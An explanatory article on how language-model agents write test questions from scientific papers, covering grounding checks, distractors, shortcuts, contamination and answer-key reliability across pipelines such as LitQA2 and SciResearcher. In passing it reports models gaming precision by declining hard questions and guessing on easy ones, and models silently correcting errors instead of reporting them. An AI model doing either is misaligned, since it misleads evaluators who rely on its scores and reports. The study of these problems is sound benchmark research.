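# How language-model agents write test questions from academic papers: grounding, wrong options and shortcut answers

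## What must a test question written from a paper do?

In automated question writing, language models turn documents, often scientific papers, into test questions. An agent reads a paper and returns a question, the correct answer, a few wrong answers and the passage that supports the correct one. Other models then answer the questions. Researchers call a collection of such questions and its scoring rules a benchmark. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and to check whether a new version is better than the old one. Some also use them to judge risk, as the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) does for a coding model's knowledge of biology. The score is an indirect measure of something harder to observe, such as whether a model could find the result that a biologist needs, and badly written questions can make it inaccurate without anyone noticing.

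A multiple-choice question has a stem (the text of the question), a key (the answer recorded as correct) and distractors (the wrong options). Suppose botanists switch off four genes in a desert moss, A, B, C and D, one at a time, and publish a paper reporting that plants without gene C never recover from two days of drying. The stem might be "Which gene does this moss need to recover from drying?" The key is C, and the distractors are A, B and D.

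A model can answer that question alone or as part of an agent. Alone, it has only what it learned in training, stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this a closed-book test. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search for a paper, read some of it, and search again if it was the wrong one before answering. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a trial of GPT-5.4 on 91 questions about biology papers, without answer options. The model got 17.6% right from memory, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with a search tool for the life-science literature.

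Papers suit a test of searching and reading. A recent paper may have appeared after the model's training ended, in which case the model cannot have memorised it. Papers also contain specialised details that may appear in no other document, such as the survival rate of moss without gene C. A grader can check the answer key by opening the paper at the right passage, but this confirms only that the botanists reported the result, which may be wrong.

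### LitQA2, the expert-written model

The 91 questions came from LitQA2, the literature part of LAB-Bench. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, announced LAB-Bench in July 2024 as a set of 2,457 biology questions in eight categories. Most science benchmarks of the time measured knowledge, but Rodriques (2024), in *LAB-Bench*, presented the new set as a test of whether models can do research tasks, such as extracting a finding from the literature or reasoning about a figure. He chose multiple choice because he did not think models could reliably grade free answers in most of the categories.

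Experts wrote LitQA2's 248 questions by hand, and automated pipelines aim for much the same properties. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), who also built the agent PaperQA2 to answer the questions, give the fullest account of the rules in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*. The answer must be in the main body of a paper, not in its abstract, and ideally appears only once in the scientific literature. Abstracts circulate more widely than the rest of a paper, in databases, search results and training data, so a question that the abstract answers is a poor test of whether anyone read the rest. Because the answer should appear only once, graders can also check whether the paper that the agent cites matches the source paper identified with each question.

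The question writers looked for obscure intermediate findings in papers less than three years old. Each question had to require some reasoning, and its answer could not be a direct quotation. The writers took wrong options from the same paper (such as other genes it discusses) or from their own knowledge. They periodically tried drafts on ChatGPT, with logging switched off, to see whether a model could already answer them and to collect ideas for plausible wrong options. They also often searched Google Scholar to check whether the exact sentence turned up immediately. FutureHouse then dropped any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source.

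Results in *MuninAI* (2026) suggest that the rule about abstracts works. On 199 LitQA2 questions, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model scored 38.7% alone, 21.1% with five retrieved abstracts in the prompt, and 87.4% with a full set of search and reading tools. Much of the drop with abstracts came from the model declining to answer half of the questions when the abstracts did not contain the answer, though it might have guessed some of them correctly.

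PaperQA2 could decline to answer because every LitQA2 question has an extra option, "Insufficient information to answer this question". This option is the correct answer for a few questions that were deliberately made unanswerable. For the rest it counts as a refusal, so the test can report two scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly. PaperQA2 declined about 22% of the time and scored 66.0% for accuracy and 85.2% for precision. Nine people who held or were working towards a doctorate, with about a week and any search tool they liked, averaged 67.7% and 73.8%. The agent and the experts therefore gave about as many right answers, but the experts gave roughly twice as many wrong ones. Without the extra option, both would have had to guess when unsure, and the test would have hidden this difference.

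### The requirements

Most of what a question from a paper must do follows from these rules. Some requirements concern grounding, which means tying the question and its key to an identified passage, table or figure. The paper must really support the key, no other option may also be true, and one paper must be enough to settle the matter. The distractors have to be fair, in the sense that someone who knows the field but has not read the paper would find them believable. The remaining requirements exclude shortcuts, which are ways to reach the key without the reading or reasoning that the question is meant to test. A model might spot the key from the look of the options, remember it, match words between the stem and a passage, or find it on a page of search results. The moss paper can go wrong in each of these ways:

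| Requirement | An invented failure |
|---|---|
| The paper supports the key | The botanists dried only seedlings, and the stem is about adult plants. |
| Only one option is true | The options include "gene C" and "a gene on chromosome 4", which is where gene C lies. |
| One paper is enough | The stem compares the moss with a fern whose results appear only in another paper. |
| The distractors are fair | The wrong options are insulin, caffeine and table salt. |
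| The options do not betray the key | Three options are bare gene names, and the key is a gene name with a careful explanation attached. |
| Memory is not enough | "Which molecule carries the moss's genes?" |
| Word matching is not enough | The stem repeats a sentence from the results section and leaves out only the gene's name. |
| A quick search is not enough | The university's press release has the headline "Gene C brings dried moss back to life". |

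LitQA2 tests searching, so an agent that searches for the moss paper, opens it and reads its results is answering the question as intended. A question fails the search requirement if a search reveals the answer before the agent has opened anything.

LitQA2 itself meets some requirements better than others. GPT-5.4's score of 17.6% suggests that the questions are hard to answer from memory, but they are more vulnerable to word matching. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) ranked sets of candidate passages for LitQA2 questions using BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with a query. The right passage came first 67% of the time, compared with 46% for Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries with passages from Wikipedia. Because the candidates were supplied, the result shows how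 easily a program can pick out the right passage, not how hard the paper is to find. It still means that the experts' wording often stayed close to the source's.

Rodriques acknowledged that a model can beat chance by eliminating unlikely distractors and guessing among the remaining options. Letting models decline to answer helps separate ignorance from error, but it also lets them choose which questions to guess on. In LAB-Bench's hardest category, planning DNA cloning experiments, some models reached above-chance precision by declining the hard questions and guessing on the easier ones, though they couldn't work out the answer to any of them.

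### Where the requirements conflict

Asking about obscure details is the simplest way to keep a model from answering from memory, and LitQA2's writers did this deliberately. Taken further, this approach leads to questions like "For how many minutes did the botanists spin the moss samples in the centrifuge?" No model remembers the number and probably only one paper contains it, but no scientist would ever need to know it. The question passes nearly every check in the table but measures very little beyond the ability to locate a number.

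The "only once" rule favours answers that only one group has reported and no other paper has confirmed. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes later guidance from FutureHouse, which adds that no other source may contradict the answer. That helps, although the absence of contradiction is weaker evidence than confirmation. A question can also stop meeting the rule over time, because once other botanists cite the result about gene C, the answer appears in several papers. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in its version of LitQA2 by having agents search a fixed collection and showing them only papers from before 17 October 2024. The original release named no fixed collection, as Ai2, the institute behind AstaBench, points out, so two agents with different access to papers were in effect taking different tests.

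Other requirements also conflict. Leaving the moss's name out of the stem makes the question harder to search for, but the question may then fit an experiment on another moss. Distractors from the same paper, such as gene B, are more plausible than caffeine, but gene B may have had a small effect too, which would make it partly correct.

Making questions harder can also make their answer keys less reliable. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, chosen partly to defeat the best models. FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading against the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. The exam's organisers later did their own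 check and put the figure at 18%. It is hard to tell a wrong key from a hard question by scores alone, because good models score badly on both.

### Why hand the writing to an agent

Having experts write questions takes time and money. FutureHouse paid its outside writers the equivalent of at least $50 an hour, and its own researchers carefully reviewed the first ten or so questions from each new writer before trusting the rest. Nearly 1,000 experts produced the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Scale AI, which helped organise the exam, reports that 13,000 candidate questions went to expert review for an initial release of 3,000.

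The result is often a small test. AstaBench's version of LitQA2 has 75 questions in its main set because it keeps only questions whose papers are available in full text. At that size, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is wider than the gap between many competing agents.

Test questions can also leak. In a third round of human testing, Skarlinski and colleagues found several people scoring above 90% on sets of questions where the earlier average had been 66.3%. FutureHouse had put the first 147 questions on GitHub, a public site for code and data, other websites had copied some of them, and Google had indexed the copies. Anyone who searched for one of those questions got a result immediately. The researchers discarded the affected answers. Such copies can also end up in the training data for the next generation of models, and then even a closed-book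 score means little.

One remedy is to keep test material secret. FutureHouse withheld 20% of LAB-Bench to monitor for this kind of contamination, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme at NIST, the US standards agency, that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Another remedy is to keep writing new questions. After tuning PaperQA2 on the first 147 questions, Skarlinski and colleagues had experts write 101 more to see whether the agent had merely adapted to the old set. Using GPT-4-Turbo, it scored 64.4% on the old questions and 63.7% on the new ones. Its precision fell from 91.3% to 81.8%, though the margins of error are wide.

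An agent that writes questions could repeat that exercise every month, using papers that did not exist the month before. There is no settled standard for judging whether its questions would be as good as the experts'. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide in early 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Pipeline developers therefore write their own rules, some of which look familiar. In *SciResearcher*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) instruct their agent to write questions that rely on a single authoritative source, have plausible wrong options and cannot be answered through trivia, keywords or a generic web search.

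## How does an agent turn a paper into a question?

The instructions that Zheng and colleagues give their question-writing agent are part of a longer pipeline, SciResearcher, which covers biology and chemistry. The pipeline starts from a scientific term, such as the name of a protein, and the agent has to find a paper worth asking about. One branch writes questions about findings, like the one about gene C in the moss, and another writes questions whose answers a solver has to calculate.

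### From a term to a passage

Zheng and colleagues call the starting terms seed entities. They gathered ontologies, which are organised vocabularies for scientific fields, and had language models propose candidate terms from them. An automatic check then scored each candidate on how concrete and specific it was and how close it was to current research, and only high-scoring terms became seeds. "Metabolism" would presumably fail this check, while a particular enzyme might pass. A topic gets no questions if the vocabularies omit it or the models never propose it.

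Many earlier pipelines wrote questions about general knowledge by following links between web pages, or by building a network of facts and picking a path through it. Zheng and colleagues argue that this works badly at the frontier of science. A newly studied protein rarely has a Wikipedia-style page that links to everything else about it. The relevant findings are in papers with few links to one another, and similar measurements can mean different things in different experiments. The agent therefore runs new searches for every seed.

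The agent first plans three to five queries aimed at papers, preprints and scientific databases. In these "scout searches" it sees only titles and snippets of text, and it picks results by their relevance, the quality of the journal or site, and how specific the evidence looks. It then passes the chosen web address to a sub-agent, a separate model session with a narrower job. The sub-agent opens the paper, extracts the key evidence and separates facts that stand on their own, such as the role of gene C in the moss paper, from details that belong to one study, such as the time in the centrifuge. Zheng and colleagues also require the question to be "scientifically meaningful". Both instructions guard against trivia, though they depend on a language model's judgement of what a scientist would care about.

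### From a passage to a draft

The draft question must contain the seed entity or be based directly on it. The single-source rule applies only at this stage, because later steps add sources. Zheng and colleagues prefer multiple-choice questions with at least three wrong options, which they call confounders. These must be plausible, unbiased and challenging. "Unbiased" presumably means that the form of the options should not favour any one of them.

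The agent returns its draft as a structured record that other programs can read. For the moss paper, with an invented species name, the record might hold the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Which gene does the moss *Exemplum aridum* need to recover from two days of drying? |
| Answer | Gene C |
| Question type | Multiple choice |
| Confounders | Gene A, gene B, gene D |
| Evidence: web address | The address of the paper |
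| Evidence: paper title | "Four genes and drying tolerance in a desert moss" |
| Evidence: paragraph | The exact sentences reporting that plants without gene C never recovered |
| Evidence: context | The botanists switched off one gene at a time in adult plants. |

The answer field holds the text of the answer instead of a letter, so a later step can shuffle the options without making the answer key wrong. The exact paragraph matters more, because a person or a program can search the paper for it and notice if it isn't there. A summary in the agent's own words would be much harder to check. The context field can hold conditions that the paragraph leaves out, such as the age of the plants.

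These steps don't guarantee a good question. For example, Zheng and colleagues tell the agent that the address must be real and verified, but a language model can still invent one. The pipeline therefore runs a diagnostic pass over the drafts to check whether the evidence supports the claim, whether there are shortcuts and whether the question makes sense overall. A further step proofreads the text, makes details that hint at the answer less direct and improves the balance of the options.

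### Adding steps to a question

A single-source question takes one successful search. SciResearcher makes it harder by removing a name from the stem, so that the solver has to work out the name. This turns it into a multi-hop question, which needs two or more pieces of evidence, each found with the help of the one before.

The anchor is the name to remove from the stem. It must not appear in any of the answer options, where a solver could read it. The question must become much harder or impossible without it, and it must be specific enough to support another search. For example, Zheng and colleagues prefer AXL, a particular protein, to "receptor tyrosine kinase", the family it belongs to. If no term in the stem qualifies, the model returns nothing.

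In the moss question, the species name qualifies as an anchor because the options are all genes, and without the name nobody can tell which moss the question is about. A new web agent searches for other evidence about *Exemplum aridum* and writes a second question whose answer is that name. It might find a survey of desert plants and ask, "Which moss covers more of the northern dunes than any other?" The pipeline then combines the two questions: "One moss covers more of the northern dunes than any other. Which gene does it need to recover from two days of drying?" The key is still gene C, but the solver has to find the survey before it can find the genetics paper. The pipeline can repeat this with another anchor, starting a separate agent each time so that the evidence does not all come from one series of searches.

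Zheng and colleagues publish a finished example that draws on three sources. It describes a vitamin and a protein without naming either, and asks where the vitamin binds to the protein and with what interaction energy. The vitamin is one whose deficiency, when a specific antagonist induces it, causes acute brain disease and a fatty liver together. The protein has three distinguishing properties:

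- It has five disulfide bonds (links between sulfur atoms that hold a protein in shape) in its first section, where its relatives have six.
- It prefers the growth factor IGF-II to the similar IGF-I more than a hundredfold.
- Three amino acids near its other end, Ser180, Ser181 and Gln182, determine that preference.

The key is "ASN-29 with binding energy of -4.3 kcal/mol". ASN-29 is the amino acid asparagine at position 29 of the protein.

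The question is easiest to understand by starting from its correct answer, which comes from a 2025 article in *Communications Biology* about how pantothenic acid (vitamin B5) affects liver scarring through a protein named IGFBP6. If the question named both the vitamin and the protein, it would be "Where does pantothenic acid bind to IGFBP6, and with what energy?" Anyone could then find the article by searching for the two names. The first draft probably looked much like this, and both names are obvious anchors.

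One hop back, the question describes IGFBP6 by the three properties instead of naming it. All three come from *Insulin-like growth factor binding proteins* (2012), a review of the six proteins in its family. The other five proteins have six bonds in that section, and their preference between the two growth factors is only two- to tenfold, so the description fits IGFBP6 alone. The question slightly overstates the last property. According to the review, the three amino acids contribute to the preference for IGF-II, but a region at the protein's other end appears to matter too.

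The answer to the remaining clue is pantothenic acid (vitamin B5). The clue comes from a review of nutrition research, *Vitamins and Minerals for Energy, Fatigue and Cognition*, which reports that dogs developed an acute encephalopathy, or brain disease, when researchers gave them a B5 antagonist. The stem leaves out the dogs and includes a fatty liver, which the passage does not mention, so that half of the clue needs support from another source. The fatty liver matters because the same part of the review also links encephalopathies to a lack of vitamin B1, so encephalopathy alone could point to either vitamin.

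A solver may not need the vitamin clue. Once it has recognised IGFBP6, it can search for vitamins that bind to this protein and may find the 2025 article directly, because the vitamin and protein clues don't depend on each other. The number of sources in a record is therefore only an upper limit on how many a solver must read. Adding sources also doesn't make the answer key more reliable. Binding sites and energies in this form often come from docking software, which estimates how a small molecule might sit on a protein. If these did, the key is a computer prediction even though the question uses three publications.

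### Questions with a calculated answer

The other branch of SciResearcher looks for papers that contain a mathematical model, such as a set of equations for how a tumour grows under treatment. The agent runs scout searches as before, but then a language model reads each candidate paper and scores it from 0 to 10 on four metrics:

- *Model exclusiveness* is high when the equations are distinctive to this paper or line of research and are not standard textbook formulas.
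- *Search identifiability* is high when an agent could plausibly find the paper from clues in the question.
- *Computational complexity* is high when the equations need real numerical work and not just simple arithmetic.
- *LLM unfamiliarity* is high when a language model is unlikely to have memorised the equations.

These goals conflict. An obscure paper scores well on exclusiveness and unfamiliarity, but an agent may never find it. The unfamiliarity score is also only the model's estimate of what other models have memorized, which a closed-book test would measure directly.

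A sub-agent then extracts the equations, the meaning and units of each quantity, and the conditions under which the model applies. The pipeline uses these to invent a scenario. In the published example, a 42-year-old patient with a slow-growing brain tumour takes the drug temozolomide on five consecutive days in each of three 28-day cycles. The solver has to calculate the tumour's total volume on day 84, and the correct answer is 62.77 cubic centimetres. The question defines the main quantities but leaves out the full equations, which the solver has to find in a 2019 article in *PLOS Computational Biology*.

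Because the patient is invented, the article has no sentence to check the figure of 62.77 against, so the pipeline has to produce the key itself. It obtains five candidate programs from language models and runs them. It rejects the question as too easy if all five return the same number, as impossible to run if all five fail with errors, and as unstable if all five return different numbers. Otherwise, a majority vote decides the key, which a language model then verifies. Questions that fail verification go back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues do not say what happens when the vote splits two, two and one.

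Agreement among the programs is evidence that the question is precise enough for separate attempts to reach the same number. The vote also removes accidental errors, such as when one program leaves out a dose and three others do not.

A majority vote is much weaker evidence that the number is right. Suppose each program has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, and every error leads to the same wrong number. Among the questions that remain after the rule against unanimous votes is applied, the majority is then right 91% of the time. If each program has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 34% of the time, so the vote usually puts the wrong number in the answer key. The assumption about errors is pessimistic, since unrelated slips rarely produce the same number, but a shared misreading can. For example, if the stem does not make clear whether a dose acts at the start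 or the end of a day, several language models may well choose the same wrong reading.

The pipeline also discards the questions with the best-supported keys. Five matching answers are stronger evidence for a key than three or four, but SciResearcher rejects questions with five as too easy. This is another case where making questions difficult conflicts with making their keys reliable. In the rule's favour, the pipeline hides some of the equations only after it has set the key, so the five programs have an easier task than the solvers given the finished question.

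A vote also cannot show that the question belongs to its source. Zheng and colleagues describe a question about how a cell divides its use of glucose between two chemical pathways. It cites a paper on conserved-moiety fluxomics, a general method for tracing labelled atoms through a cell's chemistry. But the question uses a simple two-pathway network with efficiencies that the generator made up, and the balance equations needed to solve it do not come from the paper. Programs could therefore agree on the correct answer, 0.5833, without using the paper at all. Zheng and colleagues attribute such cases to the generator failing several times to apply the paper's equations, then falling back on something loosely related. Their human reviewers accepted the answers to 94% of a sample of computational questions but the evidence for only 86%.

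### Material for training

Zheng and colleagues intend their questions mainly for training and say that the set is not an expert-certified benchmark. They had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempt the questions, then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate the successful attempts. They trained the small model further by rewarding correct final answers. The training data contained 475 questions from SciResearcher and 252 from two existing collections.

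On 149 expert-checked biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the small model went from 12 right answers to 29. It is hard to tell how much the generated questions contributed. When Zheng and colleagues added the data sources one at a time during the imitation stage, the number of right answers rose by four with the questions about findings and by two with the computational ones, but differences that small could be due to chance. The largest gain, from 19 to 29, came with the stage that used rewards.

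Some flaws that would spoil a test are acceptable in training. If a question meant to require three papers can be answered from two, the model still practises searching, and Zheng and colleagues consider this less harmful than a wrong answer key. A wrong key is harmful in both settings, because a model loses marks on a test for answering correctly, and a training pipeline discards correct attempts and rewards ones that match the error.

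### Cutting up a fixed collection

Searching the web for each question is slow, and the result depends on what the search engine returns that day. In *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale*, Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues (2025) at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States avoid both problems by using only a downloaded set of 14,115 full papers and 8,433 abstracts on cancer and radiation biology. They used software to convert the files to text and a language model trained on biomedical writing to divide the text by meaning into 173,318 passages.

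GPT-4.1 then summarised and expanded each passage and wrote one question with seven options. The prompt forbade any reference to the source, such as "according to the study", so that the question would make sense on its own. Using another prompt, a model rated each question from 1 to 10 for clarity, accuracy, plausible distractors and educational value. Gokdemir and colleagues discarded everything below 7, which left 16,679 questions, or about one in ten. Each question comes with its original passage, the location of the file and the critique from the quality check.

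This design covers every part of the collection, and the researchers know exactly what the collection contains. With SciResearcher, nobody can say in advance which papers the agent will find. However, each question can draw on only one passage, so the pipeline cannot combine a paper's results with its methods or with another paper. It also doesn't check whether work outside the passage contradicts the key. Because questions may not mention their source, a finding about adult plants of one moss can turn into a question about mosses in general if the words that limited it were in a different passage.

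Each question probably costs little to produce, even though nine out of ten drafts are discarded, because each passage needs only a few short requests to a model. Researchers can also trace a faulty question to its passage, change a prompt and run the same collection again.

The questions were easy to answer without the papers. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 83.0% with no access to the collection, compared with about 14% for guessing among seven options. Giving it relevant passages raised its score only to 86.4%. Gokdemir and colleagues wanted to compare ways of supplying small models with knowledge of a field. A test of general knowledge in that field can serve this purpose, but it would be a poor test of whether an agent reads papers. More than a third of the sources were abstracts, where LitQA2 does not allow the answer to appear, and none of the four quality criteria concerned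 whether a solver needs the source.

### Letting agents choose what to test

In both of these pipelines, people decide what kind of ability the questions should test. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) leaves that decision to agents too. People name a field, such as materials science, and supply an existing benchmark as a starting point. Agents identify what each of its questions tests and search the recent literature for workflows, the sequences of steps by which scientists get from data to a conclusion. They then use this material to propose new things to test.

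Each proposal, or concept, specifies a scientific topic, a kind of data and the operations that a solver must perform. A recipe then sets out the steps for turning the concept into a question. One simple concept is to predict the structure of perovskites, a family of crystals, from the sizes of their ions. Following the recipe, the agent chooses a compound, puts the ion sizes and the classification rules into two files, and leaves out the formulas that connect them. In the finished task, the solver must identify the structural class of a compound of caesium, lead and bromine, and the correct answer is "distorted perovskite".

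Here, unlike in SciResearcher, the paper supplies a method. The agent downloads data from elsewhere, reuses existing data or simulates new data, then computes the answer key with its own code. It can therefore write questions that no published sentence answers, so a model can't answer them just by remembering or finding the paper. However, an outsider also has no passage to check the key against.

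The same model that wrote a task then attempts it three times. A judge, also the same model, reads the attempts and decides whether the question has one checkable answer. A task counts as easy if all three attempts succeed and hard if none does. The agent revises any task that is not both checkable and hard, for up to ten rounds. After four unsuccessful revisions of the recipe, it replaces the concept. It also writes notes on what worked, which guide later concepts. In a comparison on materials science, these notes cut the solvers' success rate from 66.7% to 35.0%.

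One of the best revisions made a task harder for a reason that a biologist would recognise. Biologists attach short random tags to molecules before copying and sequencing them, so that they can count the original molecules by counting distinct tags. In the first version of the task, the tags were perfect, and counting them gave the answer. The revised version added the kind of sequencing errors that occur in real laboratories, so some tags appeared in slightly altered copies. In all three attempts, the solver counted the altered copies as separate molecules.

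A task can also seem "hard" because its key is wrong, so that correct answers don't match it. The judge should catch this, but it may miss the same errors as the generator. Later models provide a better check. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the generators, matched 94.0% of the keys in the tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol, so few of those keys can be wrong unless the two models make the same mistakes. The keys in the tasks written by Claude Opus 4.8 are less certain, because the best solver matched only 81.8% of them. The other 18% could come from difficult questions, wrong keys or both.

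Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rate the tasks, and the generated sets received higher average ratings than the human-made benchmarks in all three fields tested. The same two models wrote the generated tasks, so the ratings are weak evidence of what a scientist would think. Even so, in materials science the models rated the generated sets lower on how well the answer can be checked, at 3.49 and 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.76 for the human-made questions.

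This design covers the widest range of abilities, but thinly, with 50 tasks per field from each generator. It is also expensive, at $22 to $59 per question with Claude Opus 4.8 and $110 to $115 with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly for building and attempting the tasks. At the $50 an hour that FutureHouse offered its outside writers, the same money would buy about half an hour to a little over two hours of an expert's time. The tasks may not stay difficult for long either. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.3% on the tasks it had written, but its successor, Claude Opus 5, scored 81.8% on them. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to keep generating new tasks, which means paying for a new set with each generation of models.

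People can also let models do only the drafting. *PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about AI research, uses 100 papers selected from a collection of 14,435, half of them typical of the field and half from its edges. Three language models drafted 2,875 questions. Experts with doctoral training threw out the trivial ones, removed obvious hints, rewrote the rest as questions a researcher might ask, and recorded the answers themselves, which left 784 questions. The models saved the experts the work of thinking up questions, but the experts still did the slow part, which was deciding whether each question was worth asking and what its answer was.

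## How is the answer tied to one authoritative source?

Without experts like PaperArena's to record the answers, an automated pipeline relies on the passage that the agent stores with each key, and developers then call the question grounded. That word can cover four different claims, each of which needs its own check:

| Claim | Check | An invented failure |
|---|---|---|
| The passage exists. | Search the paper for the quoted words. | The agent made up a sentence about gene C. |
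| The passage supports the key. | Judge whether the key follows from the passage. | The sentence is real, but it says that plants without gene C recovered slowly. |
| The passage is enough. | Have a solver answer from the passage alone. | The sentence is about "the third mutant", and only the methods section explains that this plant lacks gene C. |
| No other source contradicts the key. | Search for contrary evidence. | Another group found that plants without gene C recover if they dry slowly. |

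A short program can do the first check. The last one is an open-ended search that can never quite finish.

### Finding the passage

The first check needs more than an exact search, which rejects faithful quotes because software that extracts text from a PDF splits words at line ends, puts spaces inside them and garbles quotation marks. Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, describe a matching program that cleans up the quote and the paper in the same way and, as a last resort, compares them with all spaces removed. They decided against matching by similarity of meaning because an invented sentence on the right topic would pass.

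They used the program to grade eight models that answered questions about a paper and had to quote it. On average it found between 70.0% and 84.5% of a model's quotes in the paper. Some of the missing quotes may be accurate paraphrases or text that the clean-up could not repair, but so many were missing that nobody should trust an agent's quotes without checking them. A language model can't replace the program unless it can see the paper. When Imran and Solanky had a language model rate groundedness from the answers alone, it gave every system 5 out of 5.

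A citation can also point to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited the citations in three models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. Among citations that led to a real record, a judge model found no support for the claim in 7.6% of DeepSeek-V4's, 13.0% of Qwen3.6's and 64.9% of GLM-5.1's, though GLM-5.1 had only 97 such citations. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the body of some papers. These models were answering questions, but an agent that writes questions also has to match claims to sources.

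The passage should also come from the paper that produced the result. Introductions are full of results from other papers, and scientists often restate them wrongly. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical journals which found that 25.4% of quotations were inaccurate, with nearly half of those being major errors. In one case, researchers had counted how many focus groups other studies used, and later authors cited the count as a recommendation. If an agent took its answer key from one of those later papers, the answer could be false and still pass a quote check.

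### From the passage to the key

A passage entails a statement if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the statement. A pipeline can check a test question for entailment by joining the stem and the key into one sentence, such as "*Exemplum aridum* needs gene C to recover from two days of drying." *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that uses entailment to check generated answers. A model trained for the task predicts whether the passages entail each statement, contradict it or do neither, and the system keeps only the statements they entail. A pipeline can check distractors the same way. If the passage also entails the sentence with gene B in place of gene C, the question has two right answers.

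Liu and colleagues measured how well current models make such judgements. They paired 1,453 statements with passages, mostly from machine-learning papers. About a third of the statements were accurate, and researchers had deliberately distorted most of the others. Eight models had to sort the statements into accurate ones and nine kinds of error. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines how many cases of a category a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. When the models reasoned before answering, they averaged 53.5 out of 100 across the ten categories. The average was 94.5 when the researchers scored only whether the models correctly labelled statements as accurate or inaccurate.

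A question writer mainly needs the yes-or-no judgement, which the second number measures, but a model could score well on it and still miss many of the subtler errors. Of the 949 inaccurate statements, 431 had no support in the passage at all, which is the easiest error to spot. Only 74 were over-generalisations, such as turning a result about Twitter into one about all social media, and only 25 had support for just part of the claim. The published numbers are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report scores of 78 to 86 for recognising accurate statements, so no model's two-way average should exceed 93, yet several do.

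Their records of the models' reasoning also show that models tended to correct a wrong name, without reporting the error, before judging the sentence that contained it. A verifier might read "gene D" in a faulty key, infer from the passage that it should be gene C, and approve the question.

A question can also have sound evidence without having a single correct answer. Zheng and colleagues report that three postgraduate researchers reviewed 50 of SciResearcher's questions about findings. The majority accepted the evidence for 49 questions but judged the answer correct and unique for only 47.

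### Is one passage enough?

A pipeline tests whether a passage is enough to answer a question by giving a solver only that passage and comparing its answer with the key. *DR PIXEL* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a long series of filters used to build a 500-question test for agents that search AI papers and read the pages as images. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash extracted individual facts from each paper, added them to the abstract and wrote a question from the combined text. It then located the evidence in the full paper and wrote a short answer. Each finished question depends on exactly one page.

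| Filter | A draft stays if... | Share of drafts left |
|---|---|---|
| Coined names | a general description can replace the paper's own name for its product or test | 99.07% |
| Loose references | it has no pointers such as "this method" | 97.17% |
| Internal codes | it lists no labels that make sense only inside the paper | 96.95% |
| Single focus | it requires exactly one answer | 86.15% |
| Answer shape | the key has the right form (a comparison names a winner, for example) | 85.43% |
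| Reader's interest | someone who has read only the abstract might plausibly ask it | 26.79% |
| Phrasing | rewording can make it sound natural | 24.79% |
| Sufficient evidence | a solver with the evidence gives the right answer | 22.06% |
| Relevance | the answer still addresses what the reader wanted to know | 21.90% |
| Memory | a solver without tools fails | 14.91% |
| Guessing | common expectations, such as "the new method wins", do not lead to the key | 3.35% |
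| Web search | an agent with four tool calls fails | 3.35% |
| Figure or table needed | a solver that searches only the text fails (for questions about figures and tables) | 2.82% |
| Text sufficient | the same solver succeeds (for questions about text) | 2.33% |

The evidence check removed about one in nine of the drafts that reached it. Far more drafts failed because no reader of the abstract would have asked the question or because a solver could guess the answer.

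People then reviewed 1,036 of the surviving drafts, spending about ten minutes on each with the page and the full paper in front of them. They rejected 536, edited 393 and accepted 107 unchanged. If the other surviving drafts would have had similar results, about one in 90 of all drafts was good enough for the test.

Two of the three main reasons for rejection were grounding errors: the key contradicted the paper, or no single page was enough to answer the question. (The third was that the answer was too open-ended to grade.) The filters were supposed to catch both grounding errors, but may have missed some partly because Gemini-3.5-Flash both wrote and filtered the questions. If it misreads a chart when writing the key, it may well misread it again when solving the question, and the two answers will match. A solver that sees only the evidence also has no access to caveats on other pages.

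### Why a published finding is not yet a fact

The moss question can pass all three of these checks and still have a false key. The result may be due to chance, or hold only for the strain and drying speed the botanists used, and another group may have found the opposite.

The largest study of such disagreements for this purpose is *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026). They started from a database of relationships that software had extracted from biomedical papers, such as a drug's effect on a gene. They picked pairs for which the database listed both positive and negative findings, and collected two to four abstracts for each. An agent then sorted the resulting 88,617 questions into four groups:

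- In 37% of cases the findings were compatible after all.
- In 51% the conflict was only apparent, because the studies' conditions explained the difference.
- In 10% the conflict was substantive, meaning that nothing in the abstracts reconciled the findings.
- In 3% the abstracts did not address the question, for instance because they covered the effect of B on A instead of A on B.

These shares are rough because the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which put only 62% of the expert-reviewed questions in the right group when tested without the agent's tools. Still, the shares suggest that a pipeline that discarded every question with a seemingly contrary paper would lose many good ones.

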